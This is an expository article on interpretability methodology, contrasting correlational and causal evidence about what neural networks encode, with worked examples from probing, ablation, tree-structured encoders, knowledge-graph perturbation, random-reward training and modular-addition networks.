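# Correlational and causal evidence about what neural networks encode

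## What it means for a network to encode and use a structure

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern these operations, called parameters, by adjusting them until the outputs are close to what the designers want. A network can therefore perform well while its designers know little about how it does so. Researchers in computer science, neuroscience and philosophy try to find out what such networks have learned, for example whether a language model has picked up grammar from its training text, or whether a network that predicts moves in a board game keeps track of the board.

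Researchers usually look for a structure, meaning a set of variables and the relations between them. Examples include a parse tree, which shows which words in a sentence depend on which others, a board position, and a law of motion. Correlational evidence for a structure consists of observations of which facts about the input go together with which states of the network. Causal evidence comes from changing something, in the input or inside the network, and measuring what happens to the output. Much of the confusion in the field comes from basing causal claims on correlational evidence.

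### Layers, activations and scores

The first layer of a network takes the input, each later layer takes the output of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the network's output. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as a₀ and the numbers that layer l computes as aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁). The numbers at a layer for one input are its activations, also called the network's internal state. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. A representation is the activations at a chosen place in the network, viewed as carrying information about the input.

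Language models are the networks studied most often in this literature. Their predecessors gave each word one fixed list of numbers, derived in training from the words that tend to surround it (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Current models have many hidden layers and compute a different list for the same word in different sentences. Most learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text.

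This general stage of training is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular job, called the downstream task. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in hidden words and predict whether one sentence follows another. To make BERT classify sentences as grammatical or not, engineers attach a small classifier to its last layer and train the two together on sentences labelled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The score on the downstream task measures only the network's outputs. It summarises how well they match the labels on sentences that were not used in training, for example as the share that are correct.

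### Presence, use and organisation

Harding also considers how BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", which is correct because the subject is "man", not the nearer noun "children". One possible explanation, that BERT has learned to parse, combines three claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that a separate predictor can recover from BERT's activations which noun is the subject and whether it is singular. A stronger claim is that BERT uses the information, so that changing "singular" to "plural" inside the network would make it prefer the plural verb "wave". The strongest claim is that BERT's parts relate to one another in the same way as the parts of the parse tree. One part of the state would stand for the link from verb to subject and another for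 the subject's number, and the verb form would depend on the number of whichever noun the link picks out. A network could use the subject's number without meeting this last condition, for instance if it took the number from the first noun in the sentence and never built a tree.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw these distinctions from neuroscience, where researchers struggled with them long before anyone applied them to artificial networks. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people go on to categorise the object. The paper's example of organisation is a study of mice preparing a movement. Neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain predict the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced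 one side, its activity was displaced but soon recovered. When they silenced both, activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Researchers could already agree that the information was present and that it mattered. Comparing the two results also showed that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

Even whether information is present depends on the decoder. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that the signal leaving the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much further processing. They distinguish how easily information can be extracted from whether it is useful. A rat looking for food in a maze may encode the texture of the walls in an easily readable form without needing that information.

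### A network with two hidden units

A very small network shows exactly how encoding a structure differs from using it. The network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Input a is 1 half the time, and b equals a 90% of the time for either value of a. The hidden state has two units, h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and the output equals h₁.

| | First unit, h₁ | Second unit, h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the unit equals b | 90% | 100% |
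| Inputs on which the unit equals the output | 100% | 90% |
| Inputs on which fixing the unit at 0 changes the output | 50% | 0% |

In observational data, h₂ predicts b perfectly and the output 90% of the time. But setting h₂ to 0 or 1 never changes the output, so h₂ contains information about b that the network does not use. The 90% accuracy arises only because a and b are correlated in that data.

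The claim about organisation also fails for any structure in which the output depends on b. Suppose someone proposes that the network computes "a or b", which is 1 if either input is 1. This gives the right output on 95% of the data and is wrong only where a is 0 and b is 1. If the proposal were correct, setting h₂ to 1 on an input where a and b are both 0 would switch the output to 1, but the output stays at 0.

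*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves the general proposition that a readout can recover a property from a representation even when changing the property's value leaves the classifier's output distribution unchanged. The proof, like the toy network, uses a classifier whose output depends on some other variable.

Real networks behave this way too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, as they counted objects. In the final layer, a predictor could recover the count accurately from the activations at the patches showing objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, although a predictor could recover little about the count from them. So failing to decode something from part of a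 network is weak evidence that the part plays no role in the answer, because it may be passing on an intermediate quantity that nobody thought to look for.

### Harding's criteria for representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Harding adopts a stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which saying that a system represents something helps to explain what the system does. Harding proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property: they must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

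Each criterion has its own test. The test for information is whether a probe, a small predictor trained on the frozen network's activations, recovers the property on new inputs. To test for use, an experimenter reduces the information about that property, leaves information about other properties alone, and checks whether performance gets worse in the expected way. The way it gets worse matters because an edit can lower the score without removing the intended information. For example, if a model gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children", removing the information that the subject is singular should move the split towards 50–50. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also lower the score, but the model would still have the information that the subject is singular.

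Misrepresentation is the least familiar of the three, and information alone cannot account for it. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. Flipping an image loses no information, so the person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as before, and a theory based only on information gives no grounds for calling them mistaken. For Harding, the mistake lies in how the rest of the system treats the state. If BERT rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", one explanation is that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers can test this by correcting only that piece of information inside the network and checking whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

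Suppose the designers of the two-unit network wanted it to report b. The unit h₂ carries perfect information about b but fails the test of use. The unit h₁ matches b on 90% of inputs, the output depends on it, and on the other 10% setting it to the value of b corrects the output. It therefore looks like a representation of b that is sometimes wrong. But this change also overwrites the value of a, and Harding's test requires other information to stay the same. Harding accepts that when two properties cannot be separated in this way, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

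### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns which things occur together. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if someone changes something. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in an observed case had something been different. Evidence from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one.

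The notation do(h := v) distinguishes intervention from association. It means that an experimenter sets h to the value v and lets the rest of the system run as usual. In the two-unit network, P(output = 1 | h₂ = 1) is 0.9 because a is 1 on most inputs where h₂ is 1, but P(output = 1 | do(h₂ := 1)) is 0.5, the same as with no intervention.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

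- **Association.** Do certain activations predict whether the model will refuse? If so, refusal is decodable from that layer.
- **Intervention.** Does the rate of refusal change when an experimenter overwrites those activations? If so, they affect refusal on the prompts in the test.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt the model gave a harmful answer. Which change to its activations would have made it refuse that time?

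Interventional and counterfactual questions look alike, and if a network has no randomness, an experimenter can answer a counterfactual about its activations by running the same input again with the change in place. But language models usually pick each word by a random draw, so a second run can differ for reasons unrelated to the change. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) addressed this by working out which random noise could have produced a given sentence and feeding the same noise to an altered model. They edited GPT2-XL, already an old model, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55% of the new versions put the museum in Rome and 45% still put it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the founding date went from 1308 to 1108 and the founder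 became a pope. These answers depend on an assumption about how the noise enters, since two accounts of the sampling can agree on the effect of every intervention but disagree about counterfactuals.

A different problem arises when the counterfactual is about a concept, such as what the model would have done if it had classified the request as harmful. Researchers then need to know which activations represent that concept, and they cannot learn this by rerunning the network.

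Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of neural networks, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The share was 47% without the cases that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the classifying and agreed with one another only moderately, so these figures are rough.

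Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) do not correspond one to one with presence, use and organisation. Association is enough to show that a structure is present, but showing that the network uses it requires intervention. Establishing organisation requires many interventions, each checked against what the proposed structure predicts, so even a secure counterfactual about a single prompt is not enough. Causal abstraction formalises this comparison between interventions and predictions.

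### Necessary and sufficient components

Claims about use are often claims that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablation, which replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. Sufficiency is awkward if taken literally, because a component produces no output on its own. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore tests whether a set of components produces the behaviour when added to some minimal working part of the network.

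Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Suppose both hidden units hold a copy of a and the output is the larger of the two. If either unit is fixed at 0, the other still makes the output equal a, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the output is the smaller of the two, fixing either unit at 0 forces the output to 0, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. This second result depends on the replacement value, since fixing a unit at 1 instead leaves the output equal to a.

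Both terms also depend on the set of inputs and on how the output is measured. In the original two-unit network, fixing h₁ at 0 makes the output wrong whenever a is 1, but never when a is 0. The choice of measure matters because an ablation that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.6 has a large effect on probability but none on accuracy. Joshi and colleagues go further and treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which an average over many prompts cannot establish.

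### Relying on a network outside its test data

These distinctions matter when someone relies on a network in conditions that differ from those of the test. Joshi and colleagues list findings from earlier work that held on the original data but failed under other conditions. Some edits to a model's knowledge reverted when the question was rephrased, and some probes failed on a new distribution of inputs.

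The two-unit network shows how this can happen without any sign of it in the decoding results. The network's output matches b 90% of the time on the original data, 50% of the time when a and b are unrelated, and 0% of the time when they always differ. In all three cases, a decoder can recover b perfectly from h₂.

Interventions have a similar limit, because their results may not hold for inputs unlike those tested. Suppose the network has a third input, c, and copies b instead of a whenever c is 1. If c is 0 in all the test data, h₂ will appear unused in every experiment on that data, even though the network uses it when c is 1.

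## Why a better score does not show that the structure was encoded

Designers sometimes give a network a structure instead of waiting to see whether it learns one. They can put the structure in the input, for example by attaching a knowledge graph (a database of concepts joined by labelled links) to each question. They can build it into the architecture, so that the network combines words in the order of a parse tree. Or they can put it into the training signal, by rewarding answers that fit it. If the score then rises, it is tempting to conclude that the network has encoded the structure. Written out, the argument runs:

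1. Designers made a representation, an architecture or a training signal to carry a structure S.
2. Adding it raised the score.
3. The score could not have risen unless the network encoded S.
4. So the network encodes S.

Premise 3 is the weak point, because the designers know what they intended and can measure the rise. Adding the structure is an intervention, and a fair comparison shows that the addition caused the rise. But the addition usually introduces more than S. A tree-shaped network may have more parameters, do more computation, or carry information from key words to the output in fewer steps. Restricting its connections may regularise it, so that it memorises less of the training data and does better on new inputs. The test may contain surface cues, simple patterns that give away the right answer. Or the extra training may draw out an ability the network already had.

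### Parse trees against trees without grammar

By 2018 several groups had reported better results from sentence encoders built around parse trees. An encoder turns a sentence into one list of numbers, which a classifier or text generator then uses. An ordinary recurrent network reads the words in order and updates its state after each. A tree encoder instead merges words and phrases in pairs until one list of numbers represents the whole sentence. The tree determines only the order of the merges, which all use the same learned function.

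Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, tested whether grammar was responsible for the gains. They kept the rest of the system fixed and compared five kinds of tree, shown here for "the small dog barked":

- **Parse tree**, from an automatic parser: ((the (small dog)) barked)
- **Balanced tree**, which splits the words in half repeatedly: ((the small) (dog barked))
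- **Left-branching tree**: (((the small) dog) barked)
- **Right-branching tree**: (the (small (dog barked)))
- **Learned tree**, which the network chooses for itself while training on the task, without seeing any parse trees

The balanced and one-sided trees depend only on the number of words in the sentence. They serve as a scrambled-structure control, in which the network gets a structure of the same form without its informative content. The table gives averages over five training runs. In the tree encoders, an ordinary recurrent network first reads the sentence in both directions, so each word enters the tree with some of its context. The last column is for a two-directional recurrent network with no tree. The last three rows are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text, and the other rows are percentages correct.

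| Task | Parse | Balanced | Left | Right | Learned | No tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 92.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Review, positive or negative | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Review, one to five stars | 49.6 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| Encyclopedia category | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
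| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Missing conjunction | 53.4 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| Paraphrase | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| English–Chinese translation | 22.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 72.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 75.3 | 67.0 |

Parse trees improve translation by 0.9 points and sentence reproduction by 5.9 (first and last columns), but these gains do not show that grammar was responsible. Balanced trees match or beat parse trees on eight of the ten tasks, and right-branching trees do best on all three generation tasks, so an encoder can gain at least as much without a correct parse.

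The reading step before the tree affects this comparison. Without it, parse trees beat balanced trees on seven tasks, though never by more than 0.4 points. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) reports a similar pattern on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing inference. With the reading step, the paper's encoder scored 68.2% using either parser trees or balanced trees, and 68.0% using random ones. Without it, the scores were 67.6% for parser trees, 66.5% for balanced trees and 66.2% for random ones. Correct trees may therefore help a little when the tree receives words without context, but the differences are small and each score is the best of five runs.

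Williams and colleagues' best model that learned its own trees scored 69.5% on MultiNLI, against 68.1% for a network that merged phrases in the same way but learned to parse from a parser's trees. The higher score did not show that the model had discovered a grammar better suited to the task. They measured agreement between trees with F1, which for trees of this kind is the percentage of phrases that two trees share. The learned trees scored 23.7 against the parser's trees, lower than the 27.0 for random trees. Trees from two training runs of the same model scored only 49.9 against each other, compared with 32.6 for random trees. The model often grouped words such as "discussed the", which form no phrase in any standard grammar. A different learning method produced consistent trees, but almost all of them were left-branching.

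### Size, path length and regularisation

Extra parameters explain some gains, but Shi and colleagues could rule them out as the whole explanation. In the table, the balanced encoder scores higher than the left-branching one on eight tasks, even though both have the same number of parameters.

Path length fits their results better. In a sentence of 34 words, about the average in the translation data, a balanced tree puts every word within six merges of the final representation. A left-branching tree puts the first word 33 merges away, and each merge can lose information. To test this, the researchers generated random trees by dividing the words in half with probability ρ at each split and otherwise splitting off a single word. Setting ρ = 0 gives left-branching trees, and ρ = 1 gives balanced ones. As ρ rose, the trees became shallower and performance generally improved on all three tasks: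 noun relations, translation and sentence reproduction. Depth and balance change together in this experiment, so it does not separate their effects, but neither is a grammatical property.

Right-branching trees are as deep as left-branching ones, so depth does not explain their success. They put the first words of the sentence closest to the final representation. The text generator also starts from the left, and an early mistake harms everything generated after it. Shi and colleagues measured how much a small change in each word's input changes the sentence representation. The first words mattered most in the right-branching encoder, while in the left-branching encoder the last words also mattered a great deal.

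Regularisation is harder to separate from structure, because imposing a structure usually means removing some connections. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) studies recurrent networks that recognise spoken digits. The sound arrives in channels, one for each band of frequencies, and in the structured networks each unit receives only neighbouring channels. Networks in which every unit received every channel did worse on new recordings and had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Adding a penalty that pushed most of their input weights to zero recovered part of the difference. Some of the benefit of the structured wiring may therefore come from having fewer connections, whichever ones they are. However, the penalty also led many units to favour a broad band of frequencies, so the comparison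 does not fully separate the effect of fewer connections from that of structure.

### Surface cues and unused parts of a structure

A model may be able to pass a test meant to require a structure without using that structure. *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) used a set of grammar tests that includes one on subordinate clauses. A model should predict a main clause after "although the dog barked" but not after "the dog barked". A language model trained on words alone scored nearly 100%, because a few conjunctions at the start of the sentence are enough to identify the right answer. A high score on such a test therefore does not show that a model with trees used them.

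Even when a structure raises the score, the network may use only part of it. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained networks with a knowledge graph, froze them, and altered the whole graph. They tried swapping the labels on links, replacing each label with an implausible one, attaching links to the wrong concepts, and deleting all but ten links. They also trained a search procedure to replace labels so that the graph made as little sense as possible while performance stayed high. The table shows results for one model on two sets of questions, scored by accuracy, and for another that recommends films, scored by how well it ranks films the user chose above others.

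| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MovieLens-20M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 62.00 | 53.41 | 91.30 |
| Original graph | 68.00 | 57.21 | 97.46 |
| Labels swapped | 67.30 | 53.42 | 97.46 |
| Labels replaced | 67.60 | 52.22 | 97.45 |
| Links rewired | 67.00 | 52.22 | 93.42 |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.60 | 51.00 | 90.22 |
| Labels replaced by the search | 67.70 | 55.52 | 97.25 |

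On OpenBookQA, the graph seemed to add six points, but the model kept nearly all of that gain after the researchers removed almost every fact from the graph. When they replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros, the model still scored 66.4%. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as the larger model or its different training.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, every simple alteration removed the whole gain, so the model did depend on what the graph contained. The trained search preserved just over half of the gain, but it selected replacements that kept the answers right, so its success shows only that some nonsensical-looking graphs work. The film recommender kept its whole gain when the labels were wrong but lost most of it when the links were wrong, so its score depends on which items are connected and hardly at all on how those connections are labelled.

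### Abilities the network already had

Training signals raise the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers have found that some language models improve even when the rewards are random. So if a model's arithmetic score rises after training that rewards correct answers, the increase does not by itself show that the rewards taught the model something about arithmetic.

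Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, examined this with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They trained these copies further on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one condition they rewarded correct answers, and in the other they assigned rewards by coin toss. A coin toss carries no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement in that condition must come from something else.

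At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3, so nearly all of the gain depended on the rewards being correct. Shortly after the start of the next stage, which uses a smaller selection of high-quality, task-focused text, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, but random rewards now raised this by 26.8 points on average.

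That average comes mostly from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve copies tested from this stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. Random rewards therefore do not reliably improve a model, and they cannot explain away the gains from correct rewards in general. But a score can still rise a lot when the training signal contains nothing to learn.

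Two further experiments suggest that the model already had the ability. In the first, the researchers trained an earlier and a later copy on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy gained 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9, so the difference came from the starting model. In the second experiment, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random text. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the training helped the model draw on skills it already had. They accept that it may have learned only a more reliable way of producing its answers.

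### When the true structure wins

Sometimes a model does much worse with the scrambled structure than with the real one. In Sartran and colleagues' Transformer Grammars, a type of language model, each sentence is a sequence of words and brackets that mark its phrases. When a phrase closes, the model condenses it into the activations at a single position. The model then restricts attention, the operation through which a transformer draws on earlier positions, so that later words cannot draw on the positions inside the phrase. For comparison, the researchers trained models on false trees that were left-branching, right-branching, or reversed. In the reversed trees, the parts of each phrase change places while the words stay in order.

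Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* to test whether extra computation alone might improve scores. Adding brackets makes a sentence longer, so the model performs more computation on it. One-sided trees add brackets too. Both groups used tests that a model passes if it gives higher probability to the continuations that grammar favours.

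| Trees in training and testing | Transformer Grammar | Ordinary transformer with brackets | Zhao and colleagues, ordinary transformer with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 82.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| Left-branching | 57.2 | 64.3 | 54.2 |
| Right-branching | 52.1 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| Reversed | 53.9 | 57.3 | not tested |
| Words only, no brackets | 69.5 | 69.5 | 64.1 |

Extra computation cannot explain these results, since the models with false trees also had it and scored worse than the models with no trees. False trees do harm because the tree in a Transformer Grammar determines which words the model can attend to, and a false tree hides words needed for the prediction. The gap of 25 to 30 points between true and false trees therefore overstates the benefit of true trees, which is 13 points when measured against models given only words.

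The benefit is also specific to the score. Transformer Grammars predicted whole documents less well than the words-only model did. Sartran and colleagues attribute this partly to the restriction on attention, which makes it harder to repeat words from earlier sentences.

A better score of this kind shows that performance depends on the structure supplied, but not how the network holds that structure. In a Transformer Grammar the tree is already in the input and in the pattern of attention, so we need no experiment to show that it is present. The interesting question is what the network puts into the condensed phrase. For the model to give "waves" a higher probability than "wave" after "the man with the children", something at that phrase's position has to indicate that the subject is singular. The score does not show which activations do this, or whether they would do it for an unfamiliar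 kind of phrase.

Some of the grammatical knowledge may not be in the network. In Sartran and colleagues' grammar tests, a separate parser proposed the candidate trees, and they note that this gives correct parses a large weight. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by having each model build its own trees as it went through the sentence. Their result is better evidence that the model itself can track phrases, but it doesn't show how the model does so either.

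Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) studied a case outside language in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They built a recurrent network from the wiring of one male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million connections. The wiring stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the strength of each connection. The control networks were rewired so that each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but only about 0.6% of the original connections remained.

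On sums not in the training data, the fly network averaged 92.8% and the rewired ones 67.9%. On a task of matching simple descriptions to sequences of leg sensations, the scores were 61.6% and 44.2% (guessing would give 16.7%). In another comparison with twenty rewired networks, the fly network scored 71.4% and the best of those 58.9%.

This is good evidence that something in the wiring helps beyond the number of connections per neuron. The network had to learn addition from examples, so the result is not evidence that the fly's wiring contains arithmetic. It also doesn't identify which property of the wiring helps. In the fly, 29.9% of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, against 0.5% after rewiring. Signals from the senses also take more steps to reach the output, 2.6 on average against 1.4. An artificial network with many two-way connections and no other resemblance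 to a fly might do just as well. To find out which property helps, Cho and colleagues propose controls that preserve one at a time.

### Building a scrambled-structure control

The ideal control differs from the real structure only in whether it fits the input. Scrambling at random is seldom enough, because it tends to change other properties too. In one of the better examples, Adorante and colleagues shuffled the order of the frequency channels and then gave each unit a set of neighbours from the shuffled order. Each unit received the same number of channels and shared as many of them with other units as in the structured wiring, but the channels were no longer close in frequency. Over ten runs per condition, each with new starting values and connections, the advantage of structured wiring disappeared.

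They also tried real structures that did not suit the task. Wiring by direction of motion helped networks recognise gestures but not objects, and wiring by position in the image did the reverse. This is a useful addition to scrambling because both structures are orderly, but only one suits each task.

For parse trees, a comparable control would give each sentence the parse tree of another sentence of the same length. As a group, these trees would have the same depths and shapes as the real ones, unlike balanced or one-sided trees, but they would usually put phrase boundaries in the wrong places.

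The two versions should also match in size, computation and training. Size can be measured in several ways, and matching one measure can leave another unmatched. Cho and colleagues ran a fully connected network with about as many connections as the fly network, and it scored only 8.7% on the description task. But matching the connections left it with 5,058 units instead of 166,700, so its low score is weak evidence about the wiring. Computation includes the number of processing steps, so Zhao and colleagues needed false trees with their own brackets.

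Both versions need to be trained on the same data, tuned with equal effort, and run with several random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting values. Four runs of the fly network on addition ranged from 78.8% to 99.1%, so a single run could have made the gap look less than half its average size or considerably larger. Shared starting values can also matter. Cho and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhiman of the fly's visual system, in which most of an apparent advantage disappeared once the networks started from the same values and the controls preserved the number of connections per neuron.

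Researchers must also decide whether to scramble the structure before or after training. Shi and colleagues trained a new network on each kind of tree, which tests whether a network needs the real structure to reach a given score. Raman and colleagues altered the graph after training, which tests whether a finished network depends on it. The second method takes less computation, but the score may drop only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Tests that shuffle the words of a sentence have the same problem.

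A control can fail by keeping part of the structure. For "the dog chased cats", the balanced tree and the parse tree are identical. Williams and colleagues found that even random trees share 27% of their phrases with a parser's trees, and right-branching trees resemble English grammar because English tends to branch to the right. The false trees in the Transformer Grammar experiments kept the labels of the original phrases, such as "noun phrase", so they still indicated what kinds of phrase the sentence contained. In the study by Raman and colleagues, swapping labels at random left many links plausible. On OpenBookQA, an automatic measure of how likely the links were to be true fell only from 0.93 to 0.86. Replacing the labels lowered it to 0.27, so the steady accuracy after replacement is much stronger evidence that the labels did not matter.

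Scrambling can also destroy too much, as when rewiring destroys the fly's two-way connections. A third run with no structure helps to detect this. If the scrambled version scores below that run, as the false trees did, the scrambling has lowered the score by more than the loss of structure would.

Equal scores for the real and scrambled versions do not show that the network lacks the structure, because it may have learned the structure from the raw input. Shi and colleagues suggest this as one reason parse trees added so little, citing evidence that recurrent networks learn some syntax without being given any. Adorante and colleagues observed something similar on spoken digits, where networks with random wiring caught up with the structured ones when each unit was given more internal memory. Scores also depend on the form in which designers supply a structure. When Zhao and colleagues changed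 only how they divided the true parse trees into phrases and where they placed the brackets, scores on the grammar tests ranged from 36.0 to 78.6. The lowest-scoring model did far worse than one trained on words alone, although its trees came from the same parser.

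## How models with the same score can work differently inside

A score measures only outputs on the test inputs, so two networks with the same score may disagree on other inputs. Even if they agree on every possible input, they may compute their answers differently. This second possibility is easiest to study on a task with so few inputs that researchers can check them all.

### Adding on a clock face

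Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, a task with only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Many networks reached perfect accuracy, and in those the researchers studied most closely, the activations for the 59 numbers formed circles.

The same arrangement with 12 numbers puts each number 30° after the last, so 2 is at 60° and 6 is at 180°. The researchers describe two ways to add them:

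- **Clock.** Add the angles. 60° + 180° = 240°, which is the position of 8.
- **Pizza.** Find the point halfway between the two numbers, which here lies in the direction of 120°, and double that angle. This also gives 240°. A midpoint in the opposite direction, 300°, gives 8 too, because 600° is one full turn plus 240°. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle.

The clock method always favours the right answer equally strongly, but how strongly the pizza method favours it depends on how far the midpoint is from the centre.

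| Question | Angles | Strength, clock | Strength, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 120°, 120° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 + 6 = 8 | 60°, 180° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30°, 210° | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, the pizza method fails. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both fall on the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general, if the number a sits at angle wa, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

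- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula does not depend on c, so both formulas rank the candidates in the same order unless the factor is zero. Using several circles that order the numbers differently compensates for cases where this factor is small, because numbers far apart on one circle are closer on another. One pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

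The clock method must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention makes possible. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention. They measured how little the score for the right answer depended on the distance between a and b. Low values suggest the pizza method, and high values suggest the clock method. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. For each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

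Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They re-examined the same two networks, grouping neurons that work with the same circle. In both networks, the inputs to such a group formed a filled disc, as midpoints would, whereas the clock method predicts a ring. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons responded to the two numbers in almost the same way whether the network had ordinary or constant attention. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

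A third kind of network, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, arranged them on a doughnut-shaped surface. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened version of this surface and argue that all the networks use one general method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common method in the clock and pizza networks. In this method, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers spaced at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one number.

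Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. The original pair still differ in how their outputs vary with the distance between a and b, even if their first layers have the same geometry. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, but did not explain their algorithms. All of these networks had perfect accuracy, so their scores could not be used to determine which algorithm each one used.

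### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so running a network on every pixel draws a picture. Drawing any hidden unit's activations in the same way shows everything that unit does.

One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, without a fixed target. The researchers converted this network to a standard layered form and made a copy with random weights. They then trained the copy to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. The two networks drew practically identical pictures.

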